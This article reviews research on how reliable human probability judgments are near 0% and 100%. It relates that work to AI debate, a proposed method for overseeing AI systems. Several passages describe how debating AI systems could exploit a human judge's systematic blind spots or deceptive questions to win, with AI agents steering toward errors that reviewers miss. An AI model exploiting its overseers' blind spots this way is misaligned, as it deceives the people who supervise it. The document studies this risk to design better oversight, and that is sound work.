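# Human reliability when stating probabilities near zero or one

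## Extreme probabilities, calibration and debate

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely something is, or how strongly a person believes it. Extreme probabilities are those close to 0 or 1, here roughly below 1% or above 99%. People use them whenever they call something practically certain or almost impossible, as when an engineer puts the chance of a valve failing at one in a million or a witness is 100% sure of a face. People have been attaching numbers to their judgments for at least a century. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, begins its account of weather forecasting in 1906, when the Government Astronomer for Western Australia proposed attaching a number to every forecast.

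Psychologists, decision analysts and, more recently, AI safety researchers want to know how far to trust people's probability estimates near zero or one. Debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, has two systems argue before a human judge and rewards the one the judge believes. The mathematical case for debate depends on the judge very nearly always getting small questions right.

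### Odds and log-odds

The odds of being right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a probability of 99% means odds of 99:1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. An even chance has log-odds of zero.

| Probability of being right | Odds | Log-odds | Expected errors in a million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9:1 | 2.20 | 100,000 |
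| 99% | 99:1 | 4.60 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 999:1 | 6.91 | 1,000 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999:1 | 13.82 | 1 |

Probabilities of 99.9% and 99.9999% differ by about a tenth of a percentage point, which would hardly matter between 60% and 60.1%, but the first implies a thousand times as many expected errors. Log-odds show more clearly how much stronger the second claim is. In natural log-odds, the distance from 99.9% to 99.9999% is 6.9, the same as from 50% to 99.9%, so both steps require the same amount of additional evidence. The scale is symmetrical, with 0.1% at −6.91, so the same reasoning applies to near-certainty that a claim is false. Probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 have no place on the scale because their log-odds are infinite.

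Whether the difference matters in practice depends on how many judgments there are. At 99.9% accuracy, someone who makes one judgment a week will wait about nineteen years, on average, for the first mistake, while a training process that uses a million judgments will contain about a thousand mistakes.

### Calibration

Lichtenstein and colleagues treat a probability as a degree of belief, with no correct external value to compare it with. If a person gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and it turns out false, that alone does not show that the 0.7 was a mistake. But if the person gives 0.7 to 10,000 unrelated statements and only 25 are true, the person is badly calibrated. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and the share of such statements that turn out true. When a calibrated person calls things 80% likely, 80% of them happen. The person is overconfident if only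 70% happen and underconfident if 95% do.

To measure calibration, researchers collect many answers to questions whose truth they know or will soon learn. They sort the answers into groups by stated probability, say everything from 0.60 to 0.69, and work out what share of each group was right. Plotting that share against the average stated probability gives a calibration curve, which for a perfectly calibrated person is a straight diagonal line. A common summary squares the gap in each group and averages over all N answers:

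(1/N) × Σ nₜ (rₜ − cₜ)²

where nₜ is the number of answers in group t, rₜ the probability stated and cₜ the share correct.

Calibration scores based on the squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency work well in the middle of the range and poorly at the ends. A person who says 99.9% and is right 99% of the time makes ten times as many errors as the stated probability implies, yet the squared gap is only 0.00008. A person who says 60% and is right half the time adds 0.01, over a hundred times as much, for a far less consequential fault. Grouping answers into wide ranges makes this worse, because a group running from 90% to 100% combines one-in-ten doubts with one-in-a-million doubts. A person can therefore have a good overall calibration score and still perform terribly at the extremes.

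Measured overconfidence also depends on the choice of questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn about items that most people get wrong, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. A short test with several of these can make anyone look overconfident. Calibration also differs from knowledge. A person who answers "50%" to every two-way question may be perfectly calibrated without giving any indication of which answer is more likely.

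A single wrong answer refutes a stated probability of 100%. A person who is perfectly calibrated at 99% makes one error in a hundred answers on average, but has about an 8% chance of making three or more and less than a one in ten million chance of making ten or more. The closer the stated probability is to 100%, the more strongly a single error counts against it. If a person gives a hundred answers at 99.9999% and one is wrong, either something with a chance of about one in ten thousand has happened or the stated probability was too high. Experiments from 1977 found that people who say they are all but certain are wrong much more often than their stated probabilities imply.

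### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Each system answers the same question, then they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training pushes both systems towards whatever wins. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, which Irving and colleagues regard as something to test in each setting.

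*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An AI system has written a large pull request (a set of proposed changes to a program) that would take a human expert far too long to review in full. A second system, acting as critic, claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding system defends its work by tracing the function step by step. The critic replies that one step calls a library (ready-made code that the program uses) whose function does not behave as described in the trace. The coding system cites the library's documentation. The critic responds that the production environment, where the code will run, has a different version of the library from the one documented. The dispute now depends only on a version number, which the judge can look up without understanding the pull request.

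Each of these narrower points is a subclaim. The full justification of the pull request would be an enormous tree of subclaims, and the debate follows one path from the root to a leaf. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but one game between strong players is still evidence about it, and an amateur can count the score at the end. They also give a theorem as an analogy, in which a simple, fast algorithm replaces the human. An algorithm that checks answers directly can settle only questions whose answers have a short proof (the class NP). If it judges debates between perfect players instead, it can settle anything solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes (the class PSPACE). Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is vastly larger than NP.

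That is a large effect, and it depends entirely on the judge. If the judge gets the version number wrong, training rewards the wrong system, and the faulty code counts as good.

### Where probabilities come in

Suppose the judge looks up the version and is 99% sure that the critic is right. This stated confidence need not match judges' error rate, which is how often they get questions of this kind wrong.

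In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered hard questions about science-fiction stories they had not read, while two human debaters who had read the story argued for opposite answers and quoted short passages. After each round the judges stated a probability for each answer. They were scored on the logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, which penalized a mistaken 99.9999% twice as heavily as a mistaken 99.9%, and a mistaken 100% infinitely. The judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates. When they were at least 95% confident, they were wrong 12% of the time, although their stated probabilities implied an error rate of at most 5%. The questions themselves probably explain some of that gap, since the debaters' ratings of the answer key suggested that nobody could have scored much above 92.5%. I don't think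 they explain all of it, because the judges were overconfident between 90% and 100% in every version of the experiment.

The team traced only 13% of the mistaken verdicts to a bad question. In a third of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing sides, before the debaters could answer the judge's latest reasoning. Irving and colleagues had foreseen this danger. In their version, a debate continues even after the judge feels able to decide, because the next statement may overturn a conclusion that looked obvious.

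In prover-estimator debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, AI systems also produce probabilities. The prover divides a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover must then pick a subclaim and argue that its probability is too high or too low. For the pull request, the subclaims might concern tests of the code, and the estimator can treat any single test as weak evidence but the whole set as convincing. These probabilities are an AI's estimates of what is true, and the human judge need not state any. In the formal model, the judge is an oracle that answers a question yes or no in a single step. It cannot report being only 99% sure, although some proofs allow for noisy judges.

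How much error a protocol can tolerate depends more on the protocol and its use than on anyone's confidence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that an AI system trained through debate would be safe to use for research inside an AI company. The argument is meant to show that the system's answers are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, and that the setting can tolerate that many mistakes. It requires human judgments to be reliable enough, and the paper lists as an unsolved problem what level of systematic error would be "low enough".

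### Random and systematic error

Some errors in judgment are random. A tired judge who misreads a version number would probably get it right the next morning, and so would a colleague. Repeating the judgment and taking the majority answer makes such errors rarer. If each judge errs independently one time in ten, a majority of three judges is wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority of eleven about 0.03%.

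Now suppose that a configuration file lists one version of the library while the server loads another. Every judge who consults the file gives the same wrong answer, so eleven judges are no better than one at catching this systematic error. Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) argues that a protocol can overcome noise by asking a question enough times, but has to ask a different question to avoid a systematic error. Here, the judge might check what the running program reports instead of reading the file. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that voting can even do harm, because a majority vote turns weakly good judgments into strong ones but makes weakly bad judgments worse.

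Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic errors. This is reasonable for training, which averages rewards over a great many debates, but less so when someone acts on a single verdict, because its random error isn't averaged out.

Systematic errors also matter more in debate than in an ordinary survey, because a debater who can benefit from a judge's blind spot has an incentive to steer towards it. The experiment in the 2018 proposal illustrates this on a small scale. An image classifier stood in for the human judge and saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With randomly chosen pixels it was right 59.4% of the time, and its errors were scattered. When two programs debated by choosing which pixels to reveal, accuracy rose to 88.9%, but the lies that still succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues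 attributed the pattern to a quirk of the rules, which let players reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, but the debaters still found and used that quirk. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar worry that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

An error rate measured on everyday questions may be a poor guide to how often judges err on the questions that trained debaters put to them. Irving's 2025 post describes the bad case, in which judges are wrong on only a tiny fraction of ordinary questions, but most debates end on questions in that fraction.

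Irving and Askell suspect that debate corrects a judge's weaknesses when the judge's ability is above some threshold, and amplifies them when it is below. They offer this as an intuition and do not claim to know on which side of the threshold people fall. Experiments can help where researchers know the right answers, but debate is meant to settle questions where nobody does, and there the judge's own confidence may be the only number available. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests giving more weight to judgments that people make with more confidence, and less to people who are poorly calibrated. At the extremes, this helps only if a person who says 99.99% is right more often than one who says 99%. It remains open whether human judgments can be as reliable as the proofs assume, and whether a person's stated probability can show that they are.

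## How often people are wrong when they say they are certain

*Knowing with Certainty* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1977) looks only at the answers people were surest of and counts how many were wrong. Most earlier research on calibration compared confidence with accuracy across the whole scale. People in the study could state odds as high as a million to one, so the results also show whether people are more reliable when they give odds a thousand times higher.

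### Answers given a probability of 1

In Experiment 1, 361 people answered general-knowledge questions in four formats. For a question about absinthe, people given the open format completed a sentence saying what absinthe is and gave the probability that they were right. In another format, people read a single statement, such as that absinthe is a precious stone, and gave the probability that it was true. The other two formats offered a choice between a precious stone and a liqueur. In one, people picked an option and gave a probability from 0.5 to 1 that it was correct. In the other, they gave a probability from 0 to 1 that a particular option was correct. Absinthe is a liqueur. Plous, describing these experiments in his textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, suggests that people confuse it with amethyst.

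When people gave an answer a probability of 1.00, they were wrong 17% to 28% of the time, depending on the format. In formats that allowed a probability of zero, 20% to 30% of the answers that people ruled out completely were correct.

Rounding could explain a little of this. Someone who feels 97% sure may round up to 1.00, and would then be wrong 3% of the time without having misjudged anything. But rounding can't explain an error rate of 17% unless people who feel only 83% sure also round up to 1.00. A more serious worry is that a probability scale leaves little room to distinguish between high degrees of certainty, so the next experiments used odds instead.

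### Odds of a thousand or a million to one

Experiment 2 used 106 pairs of causes of death, such as leukemia and drowning. People chose the cause that killed more Americans and then wrote down the odds that they were right, using any number they liked. Experiment 3 also used causes of death but began with a lecture on odds. In Experiment 4, people again answered general knowledge questions and still gave odds. The table shows the share of answers that were right at several of the most commonly used odds, with the number of answers in brackets.

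| Stated odds | Accuracy implied | Experiment 2 (causes of death) | Experiment 3 (causes of death, with lecture) | Experiment 4 (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | 75% | 71% (189) | 65% (252) | 76% (157) |
| 10:1 | 91% | 66% (1,167) | 76% (390) | 74% (376) |
| 100:1 | 99% | 73% (1,180) | 87% (319) | 80% (376) |
| 1,000:1 | 99.9% | 81% (862) | 84% (219) | 88% (334) |
| 10,000:1 | 99.99% | 87% (459) | 92% (138) | 89% (263) |
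| 100,000:1 | 99.999% | 85% (163) | 96% (23) | 92% (134) |
| 1,000,000:1 | 99.9999% | 90% (157) | 96% (47) | 94% (360) |

People in Experiment 2 were close to calibrated when they gave odds of 3:1. Their accuracy barely changed between 3:1 and 100:1. Above 100:1 it rose, but far more slowly than the odds.

When the stated odds rose from 1,000:1 to 1,000,000:1, the error rate fell from 19% to 10%, although it should have fallen by a factor of about a thousand. In log-odds, stated confidence rose by 6.9, while accuracy rose by only about 0.75. About 16 of the 157 answers given odds of 1,000,000:1 were wrong, whereas calibrated answers would almost certainly have included no errors. Experiment 4 shows much the same pattern, with error rates of 12% at 1,000:1 and 6% at 1,000,000:1.

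This matters when combining judgments by giving more weight to the confident ones. Suppose one judge puts the odds at 1,000:1 that a claim is true and another, with separate evidence, puts them at 1,000,000:1 that it is false. Taken at face value, these judgments combine to odds of 1,000:1 that the claim is false. If both judges are only as reliable as the people in Experiment 2, their odds of being right are about 4:1 and 9:1. The second judge still deserves more weight, but the combined odds that the claim is false are only about 2:1.

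The twenty-minute lecture in Experiment 3 was a check that people understood the odds they were writing. According to Plous, it included a chart matching odds to probabilities and gave special attention to odds between 1:1 and 2:1, where people express real doubt. The lecture made people more cautious. Among answers at the most commonly used odds, the share at 1,000:1 or above was 27% in Experiment 2 and 14% in Experiment 3. Accuracy at 100:1 was much higher in Experiment 3 than in Experiment 2 (87% against 73%), but accuracy at 1,000:1 was only slightly higher (84% against 81%). The lecture seems to have persuaded people to use very high odds less often, without making those odds match how often they were right.

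The last two rows for Experiment 3 show 96% correct, based on only 47 answers with two errors and 23 answers with one. Even the larger cells are less reliable than their counts suggest, because the answers came from the same people and the same questions, and one misleading pair of diseases could produce dozens of errors. That uncertainty could move the figures by several percentage points, but not enough to reduce a 10% error rate to one in a million.

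### Betting on the answers

People might write 1,000:1 as a figure of speech, without believing it. To find out, the team described a game to 42 people who had already stated their odds. For each answer given odds of 50:1 or higher, the experimenter would draw a chip from a bag of 100 white chips and 2 red ones, then put it back. The player would pay a dollar if the answer was wrong and receive a dollar if the chip was red. A red chip comes up once in 51 draws on average, so players whose stated odds were accurate would, on average, break even or come out ahead.

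Of the 42 people, 39 were willing to play some version of the game. According to Plous, their overconfidence would have cost them more than $140 in total if the experimenters had collected.

Accepting a hypothetical bet risks no money, so the team then offered a real bet to another group. Thirteen of the 19 people agreed to play. They had given odds of at least 50:1 on 387 answers, and 46 of those answers (12%) were wrong. If all the odds had been exactly 50:1 and accurate, they would have made about eight mistakes, and the higher odds they gave on some answers implied even fewer. Every player would have lost between $1 and $11, but the experimenters waived the payments.

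The games show that most people were not idly exaggerating when they gave these numbers. They are weaker evidence on whether money would make people's odds more accurate, because the sums were small and, in the first game, people were offered the bet only after they had written down their odds, so it could not have made them think harder about the questions. Six of the 19 also declined the real bet, and some of them may have trusted their numbers less than they had claimed. On whether offering money beforehand would help, Plous cites a 1974 study by Joan Sieber in which overconfidence increased when people had more reason to do well.

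### Deceptive questions

Psychologists call a question deceptive if most people get it wrong, usually because something familiar suggests the wrong answer. The question about where potatoes come from is one example. In a reader survey, the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to public policy, asked another, which was whether heart disease is the biggest cause of death worldwide. It is, but only 35% of respondents said so, and average confidence in the answers was 73%.

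Deceptive questions only partly explain the high error rates in the 1977 experiments. With every question included, about 16% of answers given odds of 1,000:1 or higher were wrong in Experiment 2, 11% in Experiment 3 and 9% in Experiment 4. Fischhoff and colleagues recalculated the error rates without the deceptive questions for answers at odds of at least 50:1, 100:1 and 1,000:1. The rates fell but still exceeded the maximums those odds allow, which are about 2%, 1% and 0.1%. The errors also did not come from just a few unusually reckless people.

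Supporters of the ecological approach take the criticism further. They argue that people learn which cues to trust from the world around them, and look overconfident because researchers pick questions on which those cues fail. Koriat (2018) reviews the evidence in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*. In experiments by Gigerenzer and colleagues (1991), people were strongly overconfident on questions that researchers had chosen informally, but the bias disappeared when the researchers drew questions at random from a defined class.

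That result is strong evidence about average confidence but weaker evidence about certainty. A person who is 60% sure of half their answers and 100% sure of the rest, and is right 80% of the time in both groups, is not overconfident on average, but one in five of their certain answers is wrong. To show that certainty is reliable on ordinary questions, researchers would have to report the error rate for certain answers separately.

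Koriat's sixteen experiments suggest why deceptive questions are so troublesome. On questions that most people got right, greater confidence went with greater accuracy, but on questions that most people got wrong, those who chose the wrong answer were surer of it than those who chose the right one. Confidence seems to follow how obvious an answer feels, which is usually a good guide to the truth but a bad one on deceptive questions.

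Warning people about deceptive questions does not help much. In *Can People Identify "Deceptive" or "Misleading" Items*, participants who knew that some of the questions would be deceptive, or even that exactly half would be, could not tell which ones they were. For general-knowledge questions, they could do so only once they knew the correct answers. Group discussion of deceptive questions increased both the number of errors and people's confidence in them. A majority vote cannot remove these errors because they are systematic. Someone estimating how often people are wrong in daily life might reasonably exclude most deceptive questions, but someone designing a debate cannot, since a dishonest debater gains by finding them.

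### Mistaking an inference for a memory

Fischhoff and colleagues attribute false certainty to people mistaking inference for memory. Remembering a fact feels like looking it up, but people reconstruct much of what they think they remember. Someone who half-remembers that "absinthe" names a purple gem, for example, fills in the rest and feels that they know it. People should be less certain of an inference when they doubt any of its assumptions. But a memory doesn't seem to have assumptions, so people who mistake an inference for a memory don't look for any to question.

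In a follow-up study, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) divided the process of judging confidence into two stages. A person first forms a sense of confidence from internal cues, such as a feeling of doubt, and then turns it into a number. Either stage can produce false certainty. If someone feels no doubt because they never noticed an assumption, asking for odds instead of a probability will not help, which fits the results of Experiment 2. Noise in the ratings also accounts for part of measured overconfidence, according to the review of human research in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026).

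A more recent recognition experiment, *Does the Experience of Remembering Differentially Influence the Factual Accuracy of Recognition*, supports the idea that wrong certainty tends to come from inference. People picked out pictures they had seen before. Their confidence predicted their accuracy when they had the experience of remembering the picture, but without that experience, their accuracy was the same however confident they were.

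Other evidence comes from surveys that asked the same people the same questions twice, weeks or months apart. *Measuring Misperceptions?* (Graham, 2022) examined respondents who had said they were 100% certain. In the second survey, those who had been right gave their original answer an average probability of about 0.95, while those who had been wrong gave theirs only about 0.75. One respondent was at first 87% sure that Barack Obama had never released his birth certificate, reasoning that there would be no controversy if he had. In the second survey, the same person was 75% sure that he had released it. Graham calls such answers "miseducated" guesses, which people work out on the spot from whatever comes to mind and which can therefore change from one survey to the next.

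Asking again after a delay is useful because it reveals some, though not all, of the false certainty that can't be seen in a single rating. An average of 0.75 is well above an even chance, so people who were certain and wrong still leaned towards the same wrong answer, which means that only part of their error was random and the rest would recur.

### Later tests of certainty

Three years later, Koriat and colleagues still summarized the 1977 work as showing roughly one error in five among answers given a probability of 1.00. Errors were even more common in studies that asked people for a range they were 98% sure contained an unknown quantity. Plous describes a 1982 review of these studies by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, in which the true value lay outside the range in 32% of nearly 15,000 judgments, instead of 2%.

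In the closest recent counterpart to Experiment 1, a Behavioural Insights Team survey, 1,154 readers of the organisation's blog judged ten statements true or false and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. When they said they were 100% sure, they were wrong 15% of the time. That is slightly below the 1977 range, but the comparison is loose. There were only ten statements, and most respondents got four of them wrong, so deceptive questions made up a large part of the test. The readers had also volunteered for a test of bias, and may have been more careful than most people or more interested in quizzes.

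The organisation later tested a more nationally representative sample. In *The UK public is overconfident*, Egan (2024) gave 2,024 adults thirty true-or-false statements each. Their average confidence was 83%, and they were right 68% of the time. 81% of the sample were overconfident by at least five points, which confirms that overconfidence on general knowledge is common outside universities and blogs. Egan reports averages over all levels of confidence, so the results don't show how often people who chose 100% were wrong. The median respondent finished in eight minutes, and correct answers earned nothing extra, so the survey measures quick judgments.

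Other tests have found less error. In the two experiments in *The range of confidence scales does not affect the relationship between confidence*, from 2017, people studied long lists of words or faces and then said which ones they recognised. Confidence and accuracy were very strongly related, and answers given with high confidence were highly accurate. Using a 100-point confidence scale instead of a 4-point one made little difference, which suggests that finer scales do not by themselves make people's confidence more informative.

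People in these experiments were reporting something they had seen a short while earlier, and most of the wrong options did not especially resemble the right ones. Confident errors are more common when the options are harder to tell apart. In the picture experiment described above, people who had to choose between a picture they had seen and a very similar one were right only 80% of the time when they rated their confidence from 76 to 100. Some of those ratings were well short of certainty, so 80% is not the accuracy of certain answers alone.

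Professional knowledge can also reduce the error rate. *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* (2026) reports a survey of medical residents in anaesthesiology, who answered 13 questions on how to establish brain death and marked the answers they were confident of. They were underconfident overall, getting 81% of the answers right but marking only 64% as confident. Of the 1,719 confident answers, 9.2% were wrong, compared with 37% of the rest. About half the residents still gave at least one confident wrong answer. "Confident" is also a weaker claim than "certain", so the survey doesn't show how accurate the residents would have been on answers they were 99.9% sure of. Plous lists a few groups with little or no overconfidence, including expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters, all of whom regularly find out whether they were right.

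The later results vary with the task, from strong performance on simple recognition to errors in about one in seven certain answers on a short quiz. None comes close to showing that people who say they are 99.9% sure are wrong only once in a thousand times.

### From trivia to reasoning

The error rates of 10% to 28% in the 1977 experiments are poor estimates of how often a judge in a debate would go wrong when checking a step in an argument, because the participants had to answer from memory. They couldn't consult a source, ask a follow-up question or hear an objection from someone who knew the answer. The rates may be far too high for simple checks, such as looking up a library's version number.

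The findings still give reason for caution about stated confidence. The 1977 participants understood the scale, at least after the lecture, and most were ready to bet on their answers, yet their highest odds were a poor guide to how reliable they were. A judge's report of being 99.99% sure of a step is some evidence that the step is right, but we can tell how strong that evidence is only from a record of similar judgments.

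Reasoning can also be harder than trivia in one respect, because a problem can suggest a wrong answer that feels like the result of a calculation. The best-known example is a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Mata, 2023) compared problems like this one with general-knowledge questions in two groups of students, of 59 and 90. Students were about as confident in their wrong answers to the reasoning problems as in their right answers to the trivia. On average, students in the first group thought they had solved 2.4 of the three reasoning problems but had solved 1.9. They slightly underestimated their score on the ten trivia questions, guessing 5.9 when they had 6.6 right.

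Mata then gave about a hundred people three problems with a tempting wrong answer and three without one. In a problem without one, people might have to work out the price of a piece of fruit, given that the fruit and a cake cost $8.47 together and the cake costs $6.71. The arithmetic in these problems is more awkward, but people solved 2.4 of them on average, compared with 1.4 of the tempting ones. An error rate measured on problems without a tempting wrong answer could therefore be much too low for problems that look easy but have one. People were even more confident in their correct answers to the tempting problems than in their wrong ones, so their confidence did separate right from wrong to some extent.

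In the survey *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, participants assessed twelve claims about vaccine efficacy and p-values, a common measure of statistical evidence. Those who got only seven right still averaged 80 out of 100 in confidence. More information may not help. In a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp that Plous recounts, 32 psychologists and students read a case history in four parts and answered the same questions after each one. Their confidence grew with every part, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. A debate is supposed to include an opponent who points out misreadings, but Oskamp's readers had none.

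The bat-and-ball problem also shows why debate might do better than these figures suggest. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, but the question says they cost $1.10. Anyone who does that sum finds the mistake within seconds, and an honest debater could ask the judge to do it. The students in Mata's experiments had no such prompt, so their results measure how often people stop at a tempting answer. They don't measure how often people still go wrong after someone has pointed them to the right check, which matters most for a debate.

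## Extreme judgments by forecasters, doctors and engineers

Most people in the experiments on certainty answered questions outside their work, and few had practice stating probabilities. Some professionals have a lot of practice, such as weather forecasters. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain for Tuesday knows by Wednesday whether it rained, and then makes another forecast. If practice and feedback make people reliable near zero and one, these professionals' extreme probabilities should closely match how often the events happen.

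### Weather forecasters

Meteorologists have long had a reputation for good calibration. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) described American programmes in which forecasters gave probabilities for rain and for daily high and low temperatures. They concluded that forecasters could do so reliably.

Later records are much larger. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million rain forecasts that the US National Weather Service and two companies, including The Weather Channel, issued over two years. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) had earlier examined about 169,000 forecasts for 42 American locations, according to the 2011 paper. In that earlier study, probabilities between 40% and 90%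 for the next few days matched how often it rained, but those below 30% and above 90% did not.

The company's policies explain some of the errors in its forecasts near 0% and 100%. It treated anything below 30% as dry and took less care over the exact number. It forecast a 0% chance of rain nine days ahead more than 1,500 times, and rain fell in about 11% of those cases. The later data for California and Nevada include about 194,000 forecasts at various lead times. In those data, it rained after 4% of the 0% forecasts and 97% of the 100% forecasts. These forecasts came in steps of ten percentage points, so a 0% may have stood for a real estimate of 3% or 4%. If so, the forecasters did not misjudge the chance of rain, but a reader who took the 0% literally would still be wrong 4% of the time.

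Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, explain why weather suits human forecasters so well. Forecasters have a great deal of data, including the output of statistical models, are used to expressing doubt as a number, and get detailed feedback. Their actions don't change the weather, so the feedback shows whether they were right. By contrast, a waiter who gives poor service to customers he expects to tip badly will get bad tips and learn nothing about whether he was right. Experience alone does not seem to be enough. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week but were no better than other people at judging how often certain hands come up, perhaps because they had no reason to keep track.

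### Intelligence analysts and security officials

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts by fifteen Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts gave each forecast a probability out of ten, choosing from 0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 and 10. Experts from outside the division later determined the outcomes. The analysts were on the right side of an even chance in 94% of the forecasts, and they were underconfident, especially on harder and more important questions.

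Mandel and Barnes corrected the underconfidence with a formula that amounts to multiplying the log-odds of every forecast by the same number. The best multiplier was 2.2, which turns 90% into about 99% and 10% into about 1%. They then rounded each result to the nearest point on the analysts' scale, so a 9 out of 10 became a 10 and a 1 became a 0. This reduced the typical gap between stated and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

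These results don't show that the analysts' ratings of 10 out of 10 were wrong only one time in a thousand. The scale has no point between 9 and 10, so an analyst who was 99% sure had to choose one or the other. Mandel and Barnes also chose the multiplier that gave the smallest squared gap across the whole scale, and the squared gap is a poor guide at the ends. To check the answer key, the two outside experts both coded the same 50 outcomes, and they agreed on 90% of them. The main analysis left out forecasts with ambiguous outcomes, which probably removed many of the disagreements, but the key is still too unreliable to confirm an error rate of one in a thousand.

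The underconfidence does not seem to have been due to chance. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". When translated into numbers, these forecasts were also well calibrated and underconfident.

Security officials who answer quickly and alone do far worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) covers 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials, mostly from NATO countries and their partners. In a typical question, they estimated the chances that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they considered 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. More than a quarter of their 6,835 answers of exactly 0% or 100% were wrong. That error rate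 is about as high as in the worst format of the 1977 general-knowledge experiments, although these questions concerned the officials' own field. Using words instead of numbers did not help either, since 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

The contrast probably reflects procedure more than talent. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew, consulted colleagues and had to defend each forecast to a manager, while the officials were filling in a survey. The questions also differed, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed. Friedman tested one remedy by telling a random group of officials, before they began, that earlier participants had been overconfident. Reading this took two minutes and improved their average Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), from 0.291 to 0.274. Lower scores are better,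 but answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

The Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers to forecast world events in tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Each year the project identified the most accurate 2% of participants as "superforecasters". Participants as a whole were moderately overconfident. According to Friedman, events they considered 95% likely happened about 85% of the time.

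*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used 888,328 of these forecasts to test whether fine distinctions between probabilities contain information. Intelligence agencies often express probability in a few broad categories, on the theory that anything finer is false precision. The study divided the probability scale into equal bins, replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and scored the forecasts again. With seven bins, every forecast from 0% to 14% becomes about 7%. If the differences within a bin were only noise, this rounding would not worsen scores on average. It could even improve the scores of overconfident forecasters by moving their forecasts away from 0% and 100%.

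Rounding a 2% forecast to the middle of its bin changes it to 7.1%. If the event doesn't happen, the Brier score worsens from 0.0004 to 0.0051. If it does happen, the score improves from 0.960 to 0.862. Over many such forecasts, rounding makes the average score worse if the events happen less than about 4.6% of the time, which is halfway between 2% and 7.1%, and better if they happen more often. The test therefore shows whether the events' actual frequency is closer to the forecaster's number or to the middle of the bin.

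The next table shows how rounding affected forecasts in the two outermost bins, below 14% and above 86%. It also includes a logarithmic score like the one used for judges in the science-fiction debates. This score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

| Forecasters | Brier score, average question | Brier score, median question | Logarithmic score, average question | Logarithmic score, median question |
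|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.4% worse | 0.5% better | 1.1% better | 7.5% better |
| Superforecasters | 85.8% worse | 32.2% worse | 70.4% worse | 55.0% worse |

Superforecasters lost a lot of accuracy on every measure. The percentages look enormous partly because their scores were already close to zero, so a small absolute change is a large relative one. Every figure in the table is statistically significant except the 70.4%. For the whole group, three of the four measures improved. Many ordinary forecasters who said 2% would have done as well or better by saying 7%.

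Rounding superforecasters' probabilities to seven equal bins across the whole scale made their average score 40.4% worse, mostly because it treated 2% and 12% as the same. Rounding to the categories in 2015 US intelligence guidance, which are much narrower at the ends (1% to 5% and 95% to 99%), made the score only 6.1% worse. A separate category for the lowest few percent seems to preserve most of the precision that the Brier score can detect.

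The study can't show whether superforecasters can tell 1% from 0.1%. For an event with a true chance of 0.1%, forecasting 1% adds less than 0.0001 to the average Brier score. The logarithmic score is more sensitive, but 19% of the forecasts were exactly 0 or 1, and one mistake among them would have made the score infinitely bad. Friedman and colleagues therefore changed these forecasts to 1% and 99% before scoring, which was reasonable but removed the most extreme claims. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes a related analysis in which even the finest division of the scale had only 101 categories.

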